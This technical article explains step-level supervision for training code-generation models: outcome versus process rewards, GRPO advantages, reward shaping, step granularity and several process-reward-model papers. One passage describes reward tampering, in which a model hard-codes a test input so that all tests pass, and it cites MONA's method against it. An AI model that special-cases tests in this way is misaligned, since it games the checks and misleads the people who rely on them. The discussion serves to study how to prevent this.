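# Step-level supervision of code generation with execution traces and intermediate tests

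## How code models learn from tests, and what step-level feedback adds

Step-level supervision of code generation is a family of methods for training language models to write programs. In the usual method, the model writes a whole program, a computer runs it against some tests, and the model receives a reward only if every test passes. Step-level methods add feedback on smaller parts of the work, such as a line, a function, one draft among several, or one action of an agent working in a repository. That feedback may come from running the code, from a compiler, or from a second model that scores partial work. The idea came from mathematics, where researchers had people grade the individual steps of a solution. Code requires less human grading because a computer can run a program, and often part of one, to check it.

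### Tests as a source of reward

A unit test calls a piece of code with a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A test suite is the collection of tests for one task. Take as an example a function that must return the second largest of at least two distinct integers. A model might write this:

```
 1  def second_largest(xs):
 2      best = xs[0]
 3      second = xs[0]
 4      for x in xs[1:]:
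 5          if x > best:
 6              second = best
 7              best = x
 8          elif x > second:
 9              second = x
10      return second
```

The bug is in line 3, which sets `second` to the first number in the list. This does no harm if a larger number appears later, because line 6 then overwrites the value. When the largest number comes first, neither condition in the loop holds and the function returns the largest number, an error that only one of the four tests exposes.

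| Input | Right answer | Program returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] | 2 | 2 | pass |
| [2,3,1] | 2 | 2 | pass |
| [1,3,2] | 2 | 2 | pass |
| [5,3,4] | 4 | 5 | fail |

Changing line 3 to `second = float("-inf")`, a value below every integer, repairs the program.

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to write next given the task and the text so far. The policy samples programs, a checker gives each one a numerical reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-reward programs more probable. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard binary outcome reward, which is 1 if the program passes all its unit tests and 0 otherwise. The program above receives 0 on the four tests, the same as a program that does not compile, but would receive 1 on the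 first three tests alone.

Most work on code nonetheless relies on test results as its signal. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than fifty papers from 2018 to 2025 and concluded that execution gives the most faithful reward for code generation wherever tests or a compiler are available. They name sparse feedback as the main difficulty and recommend process rewards only as a supplement that stays aligned with the final tests.

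Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten at a task has a pass@1 of 10% on that task and, if the attempts are independent, a pass@10 of about 65%. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N programs, a scorer picks one, and only that program counts. Pass@N is the upper limit on best-of-N accuracy, since no scorer can pick a correct program from a batch that has none. A better scorer can narrow the gap between the two without any change to the model that writes the programs.

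### Why one bit is little to learn from

The optimiser learns from a reward by comparing it with a baseline, such as the average score of other attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the baseline. Most work uses one of two algorithms, which differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) raises or lowers the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) according to the token's advantage, and clips the adjustment to discourage large changes in a single update. It also trains a second network, the value function, to predict the remaining reward from each point in the text, and uses that prediction as the baseline.

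*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function and samples a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With an outcome reward, every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at `second_largest` and two pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the tests contribute no gradient.

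Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, made this exact. If k of G attempts pass, they proved, the GRPO update for that task has the form

√(k(G − k)) / G × (average gradient of passing attempts − average gradient of failing attempts),

where an attempt's gradient is the direction of change that would make the attempt more probable. The first factor is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is largest when half the attempts pass, and the whole update is zero when the group is unanimous. A policy that solves a task with probability p produces a unanimous group with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts that comes to under 1% for a task the model solves half the time, and to 66% for a task it solves one time in twenty.

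The reward most often provides no signal on hard tasks. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight attempts. With 64 attempts, the figure was still 17%. These percentages are specific to that model and dataset, and would likely differ for programming tasks. One common remedy, dynamic sampling in the DAPO algorithm, discards unanimous groups and samples replacements. This keeps those groups out of the update, but the model still learns nothing from a task it never solves.

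"No gradient" needs a qualification, because GRPO's objective usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that this penalty remains even when the advantages are zero. But the penalty carries no information about which program was right.

Mixed groups have a different weakness, because GRPO with outcome rewards gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, as *VeriGate* (2026) stresses. All ten lines of the faulty program therefore get −0.58, including the nine correct ones. Working out which parts of an attempt caused its failure is called the credit assignment problem. Comparing attempts solves part of it. If every attempt in the group opens with the same two lines, those lines appear equally in both averages of Bay and Yearick's formula and cancel. The correct lines after the bug don't cancel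 this way, because they follow different text in different attempts, so the optimiser needs many more samples before their undeserved penalty averages out.

### Process supervision in mathematics

Process supervision trains a model with feedback on intermediate steps, not only on the final result. Early experiments with it used two kinds of learned scorer. An outcome reward model (ORM), trained on examples with right and wrong final answers, gives a finished solution a single score. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step.

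*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback, on grade-school problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions, and a PRM learned from those marks. When the reward models were used to help choose among 96 samples from the same model, the final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. The kind of feedback mattered more for the reasoning. Among solutions with correct answers, 19.8% contained a faulty step when the model was trained on final answers alone, compared with 11.4% when it was trained to imitate human solutions. Both figures are rough because of disagreement among the annotators.

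Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the idea popular. The team moved to the harder MATH benchmark and collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. In best-of-N selection, their PRM beat their ORM at every N, by a margin that grew with N, and solved 78.2% of a representative subset of the test problems. Because the two scorers had learned from different data, the team repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Process supervision again did better. They attributed this to easier credit assignment, since a step label gives the location of the first mistake, which an ORM has to infer.

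Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels make a better scorer for picking among finished solutions. They did not test whether the same labels make a better reward, since they did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. *DeepSeekMath* offers early evidence that they can. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, GRPO with a reward at the end of each reasoning step outperformed GRPO with a single reward at the end of the solution.

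Human labels are expensive, so later work looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces the main line of this work from Math-Shepherd, which labelled a step by whether sampled continuations from it reached the correct answer, to OmegaPRM, which used tree search to scale up that kind of labelling. Dai and colleagues applied the method to code, with unit tests in place of the known answer.

### Feedback at every step, and judgement of the step

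That substitution changed what a step label means. "Process supervision" covers both giving feedback at every step and having an overseer judge whether each step is good in itself, without waiting for the outcome. The two came together when people did the marking.

Uesato and colleagues observed that feedback on individual steps can still be based on outcomes, since a person who scores intermediate steps may evaluate them directly or defer to the outcomes that followed. Their own ORM, for example, makes a prediction after every step, but the label it learns from at each step is only whether the final answer was right.

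The two kinds of feedback reward different behaviour. Suppose the model inserts a new line after line 1 of the example: `if xs == [5,3,4]: return 4`. All four tests now pass, so any label that depends on passing them will count the line as progress, though a competent reviewer would reject it. Uesato and colleagues make the general argument about tampering, where a system corrupts the measurement of its own success. If the reward for each action depends only on an evaluator's judgement of that action, a later gain from tampering does not increase the reward for the action that led to it. *MONA* (2025) builds a training method on this principle. The agent optimises only the immediate reward for each action, which includes an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Plans that the overseer cannot understand therefore tend to go unrewarded, even if they would have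 worked.

Labels derived from tests can give feedback at each step, but they don't necessarily show whether the step is correct. The most common kind for code is the completion label, which marks a partial program by whether sampled continuations of it pass the tests. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a process reward model (PRM), which evaluates whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts eventual success. It argues that training a PRM on sampled continuations makes it partly a value model.

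Dai and colleagues accept this for code. They reason that incorrect programs are unlikely to pass several tests, so checking intermediate steps matters less than in mathematics. They use their PRM as a source of dense reward (reward at many points of an attempt) to help the policy explore. Their argument depends on how strong the tests are, and it fails with the first three tests of the example.

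Some automatic checks do examine the step itself. A type checker can reject a line without running the finished program, but it checks only types and would find nothing wrong with line 3. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) favours such programmatic checks over PRMs, arguing that a learned judge brings back the opacity and vulnerability to gaming that test-based rewards had removed.

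### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

A model given any extra reward may collect it and neglect the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a bicycle that must reach a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, and arrival earns 100. If each move in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward followed by a move back earns a net +1, so riding in circles forever earns more than arriving. In practice, a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that was rewarded for heading towards its goal, but not penalised for heading away, rode in circles around its starting point.

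Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids the trap. Attach to each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which measures progress. For a move from s to s′, add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on rewards one step later. The best policy under the new reward is then also the best policy under the old one, whatever potential the designer chose. They also proved a converse: a bonus of any other form may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task.

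This is because the bonuses telescope. When they are summed over an attempt with γ = 1, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving the final potential minus the initial one. In tasks that end, the guarantee requires the final potential to be zero (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026). The bonuses then total −Φ(start), which is the same for every attempt at the task, so they cannot change the ranking of attempts.

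A natural potential for a program is the policy's chance of passing the tests given the text so far. In an invented example, this chance is 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after line 2 and 0.2 after line 3. Lines 1 and 2 together earn +0.1, and line 3 earns −0.4. The potential ends at zero, so the remaining lines together earn −0.2. The total is −0.5, as it would be for a program that passes, but line 3, which contains the bug, gets the largest single penalty.

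The sum is constant, so shaping of this kind has no effect in a version of GRPO that adds up each attempt's rewards before comparing attempts, because subtracting the group average removes it. Such shaping can help only where training assigns advantages step by step, as in PPO or the process variant in *DeepSeekMath*, where a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that end at or after it. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy and does not guarantee that a finite training run will get closer to it.

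Many step rewards for code lack even this guarantee because they depend on the level of a score rather than its change. Dai and colleagues, for instance, add a weighted PRM score at the end of each line. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes how even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which attempts earn the most reward, and how a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts. In code, a model rewarded for each line that looks correct could raise its reward by spreading the same work over more lines.

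## What counts as a step in a program

Rewarding steps requires a rule for where one step ends and the next begins. A written mathematical solution is already largely divided into steps, because it is a series of statements that a reader can check one at a time. There is no agreed way to divide code. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodePRM* that some researchers score lines, others tokens, and others the reasoning a model writes before the code. The choice affects what a label can mean, whether a computer can check it, and how much work it takes to collect.

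### From tokens to agent actions

The table lists the main candidates from smallest to largest, with examples from `second_largest`.

| Unit | Example | Can it run alone? | What "correct" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | `xs` in line 3 | No | A good choice given the text so far |
| Line | `second = xs[0]` | Sometimes, given values for its variables | It does what the rest of the program needs |
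| Basic block | Lines 6 and 7 | Yes, given values for its variables | Right values going in give right values coming out |
| Function | Lines 1 to 10 | Yes, given arguments | It returns the specified result for every allowed input |
| Written thought | "Track the two largest numbers in one pass" | No | The plan can lead to a correct program |
| Whole draft | The complete program | Yes | It solves the task |
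| Agent action | Running the four tests | Yes, in a given working directory | It brings the task closer to completion |

A basic block is a run of instructions with one entry and one exit, so either all of it executes or none does. *Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) compared blocks with lines and functions in a debugging system. The system runs a faulty program on a failing test, records the variables after each unit, and has a language model judge whether the unit is correct. With GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, blocks gave the highest accuracy at the lowest cost. Lines did worse, probably because one line carries too little meaning to judge. Functions hid the intermediate values, and programs took about eight rounds of debugging on average. The experiment only tested prompting, so the best unit for training could be different.

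Larger units are easier to run but not always easier to judge. *Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) treats whole drafts as steps in a search. In a repair dialogue, a turn consists of a draft and its execution feedback. An agent's actions are often shell commands, which are small programs. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes a way to compare these commands by their syntax, so that credit assignment can account for actions with similar intent. But a command that opens a file is neither true nor false, and its value depends on what the agent does next.

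### The argument against lines

Several early systems used lines. The argument that lines are not natural reasoning steps has five premises:

1. A line asserts nothing that can be true or false.
2. Its effect depends on later lines.
3. A partial program often cannot run.
4. Textual order is not execution order.
5. A missing check has no line to blame.

**Lines of code are instructions rather than claims.** `second = xs[0]` only assigns a value. The claim "the second largest number so far is `xs[0]`" would be false, since the program has looked at only one number. A grader can recover such a claim by deciding what each variable should hold. If `second` should hold the largest number seen so far other than `best`, or −∞ if there is none, then line 3 is wrong. But that rule appears nowhere in the program. The distinction between instructions and claims holds for bare code, but is much weaker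 when comments or assertions state the intention.

**Later lines can compensate for earlier ones.** Changing only line 10 to `return max(x for x in xs if x != best)` makes the faulty program correct, even with line 3 left as it is. `best` is always right by line 10, so the function returns the right answer for any list of distinct integers. Every prefix up to line 9 can therefore still be completed into a correct program. Line 3 is a poor choice because most natural continuations fail to compensate for it, whereas a false statement in a proof stays false whatever follows.

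One reply is to hold the other lines fixed. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) describes a dataset in which every line of a reference solution is labeled positive. A teacher model then alters individual lines, and the altered versions are labeled by executing them. In the corrected `second_largest`, changing only `float("-inf")` back to `xs[0]` makes the fourth test fail, so line 3 is clearly at fault, though only relative to that reference solution.

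**Some partial programs can run.** Of the ten prefixes of the example, the four that end at lines 1, 4, 5 and 8 are not valid Python because they stop at a colon. The other six are valid, but only the complete program returns a number. Other kinds of code are easier to run in part. *IR4RL* (2026) trains models to write drawings in SVG and TikZ. It adds the missing closing syntax to a partial drawing, renders it, and rewards the change in visual score since the previous render. *CodeTool* (2025) has a model write tool-calling code in stages, and scores each stage partly on whether it runs as soon as it is written.

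These methods work because a partial drawing is part of the finished one, but an algorithm's intermediate state need not be part of its answer. If a trainer adds `return second` to make the first three lines of the example runnable, the faulty version returns the first number in the list and passes one of the four tests, [2,3,1]. The corrected version returns −∞ and passes none, so a reward for the number of tests passed so far would favour the faulty version.

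**Programs do not always execute lines in the order they are written.** On [1,3,2,4] the program runs lines 6 and 7, then line 9, then lines 6 and 7 again. On [5,3,4] it runs none of them. This matters when using runtime evidence to assign credit to parts of the text, but it is a weaker objection to line rewards in general, because the policy writes the program from top to bottom and training has to reward its choices in that order.

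**Missing code has no line to mark as wrong.** One reviewer might correct line 3, while another might instead change the condition in line 8 to `second == best or x > second`, which also works. To the second reviewer, the fault is a missing condition, and none of the existing lines is wrong. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same problem for web pages, where the code responsible for a failed button may be absent from the runtime trace. Its method therefore assigns credit only from successful actions. It records which JavaScript functions were active during each action and credits their text, giving less to functions further up the chain of calls.

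The five premises show that a line is correct or incorrect only in context. The end of a line can still be a reasonable place for a reward, because line boundaries are unambiguous and easy to find, and Dai and colleagues obtained gains with line-level rewards. *BoostAPR* (2026) also gives a statistical argument for program repair. Under simplifying assumptions, if one reward covers a whole output, the noise in the training gradient grows with the output's length. A repair usually changes only a few lines, so concentrating credit on them should reduce the noise.

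### Boundaries from syntax or confidence

A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program nest, with the loop in lines 4 to 9 as one branch and the `if` inside it as a smaller one. *SecCodePRM* (2026), a model that scores code for security, first splits programs at a separator, then merges or divides the pieces to match logical boundaries in the tree. *DHRCL* (2026) uses an error-tolerant parser to extract statements and blocks even from broken programs. Its syntax reward is the share of these units without a parsing error, weighted by length. A tree gives sensible boundaries but doesn't show whether the code between them is correct, so the faulty `second_largest` would get full marks because all its syntax is valid.

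Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, used the model's own confidence to divide answers into steps. They ended a step wherever the probability the model gave to the token it wrote fell below a threshold, chosen so that about 2% of tokens qualified. Answers to their LeetCode training problems averaged 5.69 steps and 14.4 lines. They labelled a step as good if any of eight sampled continuations passed all the tests, so using these steps instead of lines cut the number of continuations by about 60%.

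The resulting PRM beat an ORM trained on the same data in best-of-N selection. The team also used the PRM to choose the next token wherever the model's confidence was low. On 175 held-out LeetCode problems, this raised the share solved from 26.28% to 28.00%, or three more problems. They did not train a line-based PRM for code, so we can't tell whether the new boundaries were better than newlines. On mathematics problems, they also tried scoring solutions at five random positions instead of the low-confidence ones. Accuracy went from 90.45% to 90.22% with one PRM and from 85.82% to 86.96% with another. The exact boundaries may therefore affect labelling effort more than the quality of the final scores.

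The step boundaries fell at low-confidence points, and 80% of those points were in comments, which made up only 19% of the tokens in the code data. About nine in ten of these comments planned the lines that followed, and the rest explained earlier ones. The model was least certain when planning what to write, which is a reason to score the plan.

### Written thoughts: CodePRM

Li and colleagues treat each thought a model writes before coding as a step. A thought cannot be run, so they judge it by the programs it leads to. A search procedure builds a tree of thoughts, writes programs from various branches and runs them on hidden tests. Each thought's label is the average pass rate of all the programs derived from it. If the thought "track the two largest numbers in one pass" led once to the faulty `second_largest` (75%) and once to the corrected one (100%), its label would be 87.5%.

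The scorer is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 600 problems from the APPS collection. Its input includes the problem, the thoughts, the finished code, and the results of running that code on public tests. When a program fails a public test, the scorer rates each thought behind it, and the code-writing model revises the low-rated thoughts and tries again.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 100 APPS problems at each of three difficulty levels, with GPT-4o-mini writing the code and at most 16 programs per problem. Compared with a single attempt, the system raised the number solved from 35 to 62 at the introductory level, from 29 to 57 at the interview level and from 16 to 29 at the competition level. RethinkMCTS, an earlier search method that also revises thoughts, solved 59, 49 and 28, so most of the improvement did not require the trained scorer.

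The scorer made a larger difference when it was used only to choose among 16 candidates. Its choices solved 54, 52 and 23 problems, compared with 38, 35 and 17 for Skywork-PRM, a general-purpose PRM of similar size. Much of that advantage probably came from the execution results, because a conventional PRM for thoughts, trained without them, did no better than random scores. That PRM was also trained on pass/fail labels instead of pass rates, but in a separate comparison the type of label had little effect on the number of problems solved. Li and colleagues conclude that thoughts about code should not be scored in isolation. Because CodePRM needs execution results, it cannot score even the first thought until the program is finished, so it cannot guide a program as the model writes it.

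### Functions as steps: DreamPRM-Code and FunPRM

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *DreamPRM-Code*, proposed treating the function as a step, a unit that is part of the code and large enough to have a purpose. The same team developed the idea further a month later in *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026). They objected that scoring every line can mean hundreds of steps for a long program, and that labels from sampled continuations are noisy.

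Models often write one long function, so the team used "Chain-of-Function" prompting, in which the model is instructed to write the main function first and the helpers after it, without nesting any functions. Each function opens with a docstring that briefly describes its purpose and approach. The first step is therefore the main function with a plan at the top, and each later step adds a helper. A process reward model (PRM) scores the program after each function, and the candidate with the highest average score is selected.

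The functions only mark step boundaries, as neither system runs them separately. The first step usually could not run on its own, because it calls helper functions that have not been written yet. Its completion label is the share of sampled continuations that pass, which can be very inaccurate when there are few samples.

To correct the labels, both systems rely on the fact that test results for finished programs are much more reliable. FunPRM keeps an adjustable correction for each partial program's label and repeats two operations. It first takes one training step on the corrected labels,

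φ′ = φ − η ∇L(scores of partial programs, corrected labels),

where φ stands for the PRM's parameters, η for the size of the step and L for the prediction error. It then changes the corrections in the direction that would reduce

L(scores of finished programs under φ′, their test results).

If one of four sampled completions passes, the step's initial label is 0.25. The procedure raises that label if training on a slightly higher value would have made the PRM better at judging finished programs. It does not check the new value against the partial program. It favours labels that help predict final outcomes, whether or not they describe the step more accurately.

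The main experiment used 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest tasks, with OpenAI's o4-mini writing the candidates. Without selection, o4-mini solved 77.1%. An ORM raised this to 79.4% (104 problems) and FunPRM to 80.9% (106 problems). FunPRM solved 105 problems without the function prompt and 105 without label correction. Differences of one or two problems are too small to show that either part helps.

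*DreamPRM-Code* reports the same 80.9% as FunPRM, with identical scores at every difficulty level and identical ORM scores. Yet the setups differed: DreamPRM-Code used four candidates and a 3-billion-parameter PRM, while FunPRM used eight candidates and a 7-billion-parameter PRM. Counting the two papers as independent confirmations would be unwise.

Zhang and colleagues provide broader evidence in *FunPRM*. They tested four weaker code-writing models on 454 problems from LiveCodeBench and 340 from BigCodeBench, which covers the use of software libraries. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

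| Code-writing model | LiveCodeBench: no selection | ORM | FunPRM | BigCodeBench: no selection | ORM | FunPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 33.1 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 46.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 | 28.4 | 29.7 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 18.0 | 18.7 | 21.4 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16.9 | 18.0 | 19.6 | 36.3 | 39.0 | 39.7 |

FunPRM beat the ORM in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points, and this consistency is more persuasive than the headline result. It also beat Skywork-PRM, which treats lines as steps, in every case. But the two scorers had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using functions rather than lines as steps. Both papers used their PRMs only to select programs, not as rewards for training the code-writing model.

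### Running each function on its own tests

A function with defined inputs and outputs can have its own tests. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) used such tests to label functions in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*. A large model splits a reference solution into functions and writes tests for each one, and the team keeps only the tests that the reference passes. The model in training then fills in the function bodies. To judge one function, the system inserts it into the reference program and leaves the other functions unchanged. This defines correctness precisely for each function without sampling any continuations.

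The function labels sometimes conflict with the whole-program result. A program can pass its tests even though one of its functions fails, perhaps because the main tests never exercise the fault. The training set for the smallest model contained 1,194 such conflicts among 11,397 programs. Removing the conflicting labels reduced the benefit of step-level training, which suggests that they contained information missing from the final result. Using a language model's judgement instead of the tests made training worse because the judging model reported too many failures.

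Nechnech and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 11.5% higher on the hard part of BigCodeBench and 7.7% higher on LiveCodeBench than it did when the same training method used only outcome labels. These appear to be relative gains. The untrained model solved only about 5% of each set, so each gain is probably less than one percentage point.

### What is lost by requiring functions

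Requiring a model to write in functions may make its programs worse. Kang, Seo and Kim (2024), in *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation*, tested whether modular examples help. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite solutions into several functions, then had people merge the functions again, so the two versions differed almost only in modularity. Neither version was consistently better as examples in a prompt. In a separate test, DeepSeekCoder solved 6.1% of contest problems after fine-tuning on modular solutions and 8.7% after fine-tuning on non-modular ones. Modular planning may be more useful than modular examples. *MoT* (2025) reports gains from having models organise their reasoning into modules, though it leaves the risk of over-modularising to future work.

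Stricter separation more clearly hurts performance when the token budget is small. In *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026), a model first writes a plan and then implements each function without seeing the other implementations. Eight versions of each of three functions can combine into 512 programs, which take little compute to test. On LiveCodeBench, with a budget of 5,000 tokens per problem, this approach solved 18% of problems, compared with 29% for ordinary GRPO training. With 500,000 tokens, it solved 48%, compared with 44% for GRPO. The loss at small budgets should be smaller under Chain-of-Function prompting, where the model sees its earlier functions as it writes the next.

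Some programs also have no useful division into functions. `second_largest` is a single function, so FunPRM would give it a single score, as an ORM does. Zhang and colleagues found that o4-mini solved even some hard problems with one function. When a program does have several functions, the fault may lie in how they fit together. A helper that returns numbers in ascending order and a caller that expects descending order can each pass their own tests even though the program fails.

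## Labelling a partial program by whether it can still be completed

A function can have its own tests, but most prefixes of a program produce nothing that a test could check. The usual substitute is a completion label, which is based on the test results of programs that continue the prefix. The label's meaning depends on the rule for converting those results into a label and on how good the model is at finishing programs.

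### Three definitions of a correct prefix

A prefix is completable if at least one continuation, from any source, passes all the tests. Its success probability is the chance that a continuation sampled from the current policy passes:

V(prefix) = P(prefix + sampled continuation passes all tests).

The fixed-remainder rule instead takes a program that is known to work and replaces one line, leaving the others unchanged. The new line counts as correct if the program still passes its tests.

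The three definitions differ on line 3 of `second_largest`, which sets `second` to `xs[0]`. Every prefix up to line 9 can still be completed correctly, because a different last line can make up for the bug. The simplest such line is `return sorted(xs)[-2]`, which returns the second-last number in sorted order. If the prefix stops at a colon, the continuation first adds a `pass` (Python's do-nothing statement). Line 10 returns the wrong value and ends the function, so a continuation after it can only fix the program by defining the function again. The first prefix that fails this definition therefore ends at line 10, seven lines after the bug.

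In the invented figures used earlier, the success probability is 0.6 after line 2 and 0.2 after line 3. The drop shows that the error is in line 3, but converting 0.2 into a right-or-wrong label requires a threshold. The fixed-remainder rule needs no threshold to label line 3 wrong relative to the corrected program.

| Definition | Verdict on line 3 | First line it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Completable | Correct | Line 10 |
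| Success probability | Falls from 0.6 to 0.2 | Depends on the threshold |
| Fixed remainder | Wrong | Line 3 |

The fixed-remainder rule can also mislead. Suppose the model writes `runner_up = float("-inf")` in line 3, which is the right value under a new name. A policy can easily continue with the new name, so the success probability stays high. But the fixed-remainder rule labels the line wrong, because the later lines still refer to `second` and the program crashes on [5,3,4].

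Once a partial program can no longer be completed into one that passes, no later line can make it completable again. This is because if a long prefix has a passing continuation, so do all its shorter prefixes, since their continuations can include the missing lines. The success probability, however, can fall and then recover, for instance when the policy makes a poor choice and repairs it two lines later.

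### Estimating the label by sampling

Nobody can check every possible continuation, so the label has to be based on a sample. One common rule draws K continuations and gives a positive label if any of them passes. A prefix with success probability p then gets a positive label with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With K = 20 and p = 0.2, line 3 gets a positive label about 99% of the time. A negative label is more likely than a positive one only when p is below about 3.4%. In practice, this rule tests whether the policy succeeds more than a few per cent of the time, which is a weaker condition than most people mean by "correct".

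The alternative is to use the share of continuations that pass as the label. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* for mathematics and for MBPP, a set of entry-level Python problems. For each of 384 MBPP training problems, Google's PaLM 2-S wrote 32 solutions, then 32 continuations from every line of each solution. A scorer trained on these shares was tested on picking the best candidate for each of 500 test problems.

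When the selection combined the scores of all lines, it solved 54.2% of the problems, compared with 56.8% for an ORM. When it used only the scores of the last three lines, it solved 57.8%. The programs averaged seven lines, so including scores from the first half of a program lowered the solve rate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor estimates for early steps. A continuation from line 1 has to write nearly the whole program, so its result mostly reflects how hard the task is for that model and is weak evidence about line 1.

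Keeping the share also preserves information that the any-pass rule discards. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that, on mathematics, a PRM trained on shares classified 70.1% of steps correctly, against 63.3% for one trained on any-pass labels. The best-known experiment on code nevertheless used any-pass labels.

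### Binary search for the first failing line

Sampling 20 continuations after each line of a ten-line program means generating 200 continuations. Luo and colleagues reduced this number in OmegaPRM by using binary search to find the first bad step, so the number of prefixes to test grows with the logarithm of the solution's length. Dai and colleagues applied this search to code, treating each line as a step and using unit tests to check the continuations.

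Their procedure checks the prefix that ends at the middle line. The current policy writes up to 20 continuations of it, stopping as soon as one passes all the tests. If one passes, the first failing prefix must end later, so the search moves to the later half. If all 20 fail, it moves to the earlier half. The line where the first failing prefix ends and every line after it get the label −1, and all earlier lines get +1.

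On `second_largest`, with a policy good enough to find the `sorted` rescue, the search runs as follows.

| Lines still in question | Midpoint tested | Does a continuation pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 to 10 | 8 | Yes |
| 9 to 10 | 9 | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | No |

Lines 1 to 9, including the buggy line, get +1, and line 10 gets −1. If the policy never recovers from the bug, its continuations instead fail at line 5, pass at line 2 and fail at line 3, so the search correctly stops at line 3. The better the policy is at repairing its own mistakes, the further the −1 label can be from the bug.

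*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats this as a basic conflict, because a step's correctness should not depend on the model that continues it. Its method lowers the labels of steps that earned credit only because the model later corrected itself, and lets the scorer revise its own labels during training. Together, these changes improved the detection of wrong steps by up to 27 points of F1, a measure that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms.

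Bad luck in sampling can also give a correct line a −1 label. Dai and colleagues show a labelled program for finding the shortest password that does not appear in any of a list of forbidden passwords. The search gave +1 to every code line up to the end of a helper function, and −1 to the next line, `def generate_strong_password():`, and everything after it. That header contains no mistake, and any correct function body could follow it, but the policy failed to write one in 20 tries.

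In this example, the PRM trained on such labels was more accurate than the labels. It scored the header +0.87, the next line +0.93 and the third line −0.69. The third line is wrong because it checks whether a forbidden password occurs inside the candidate, when the task requires the reverse. A model trained on many noisy labels can average out some of the noise, though one example doesn't show how often this happens.

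### From labels to rewards

Dai and colleagues collected their labels from the kind of programs that the PRM would later have to judge. They first trained a policy by PPO with unit-test rewards alone, on a mixed dataset that included about 30,000 coding problems. They saved four checkpoints along the way and labelled programs from each. The PRM started as a copy of that run's value function and learned to predict the labels by minimising the squared error,

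(PRM score − label)².

The team also tried cross-entropy, the more usual loss for a yes-or-no label, and found that it worked less well.

A second PPO run then used the PRM in two ways. The first was as a source of line rewards. For a program of T lines, the total reward, apart from the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, was

U + λ × (sum of the PRM's line scores) / T,

where U is the binary outcome reward. The weight λ was 0.25 for failing programs and 0.025 for passing ones. Each line's share of the reward arrived at the end of that line. (This is less simple than it sounds. Qwen's tokenizer often merges a line break with the characters before it, so the team had to look for the 50 most common tokens that contain one.)

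With these two weights, a failing program receives a reward of at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975, as long as the line scores stay between −1 and +1. A failing program therefore can't receive more than a passing one, however high its line scores. Among failing programs, differences in reward come only from the PRM's scores, which give the optimiser something to learn from when every attempt fails.

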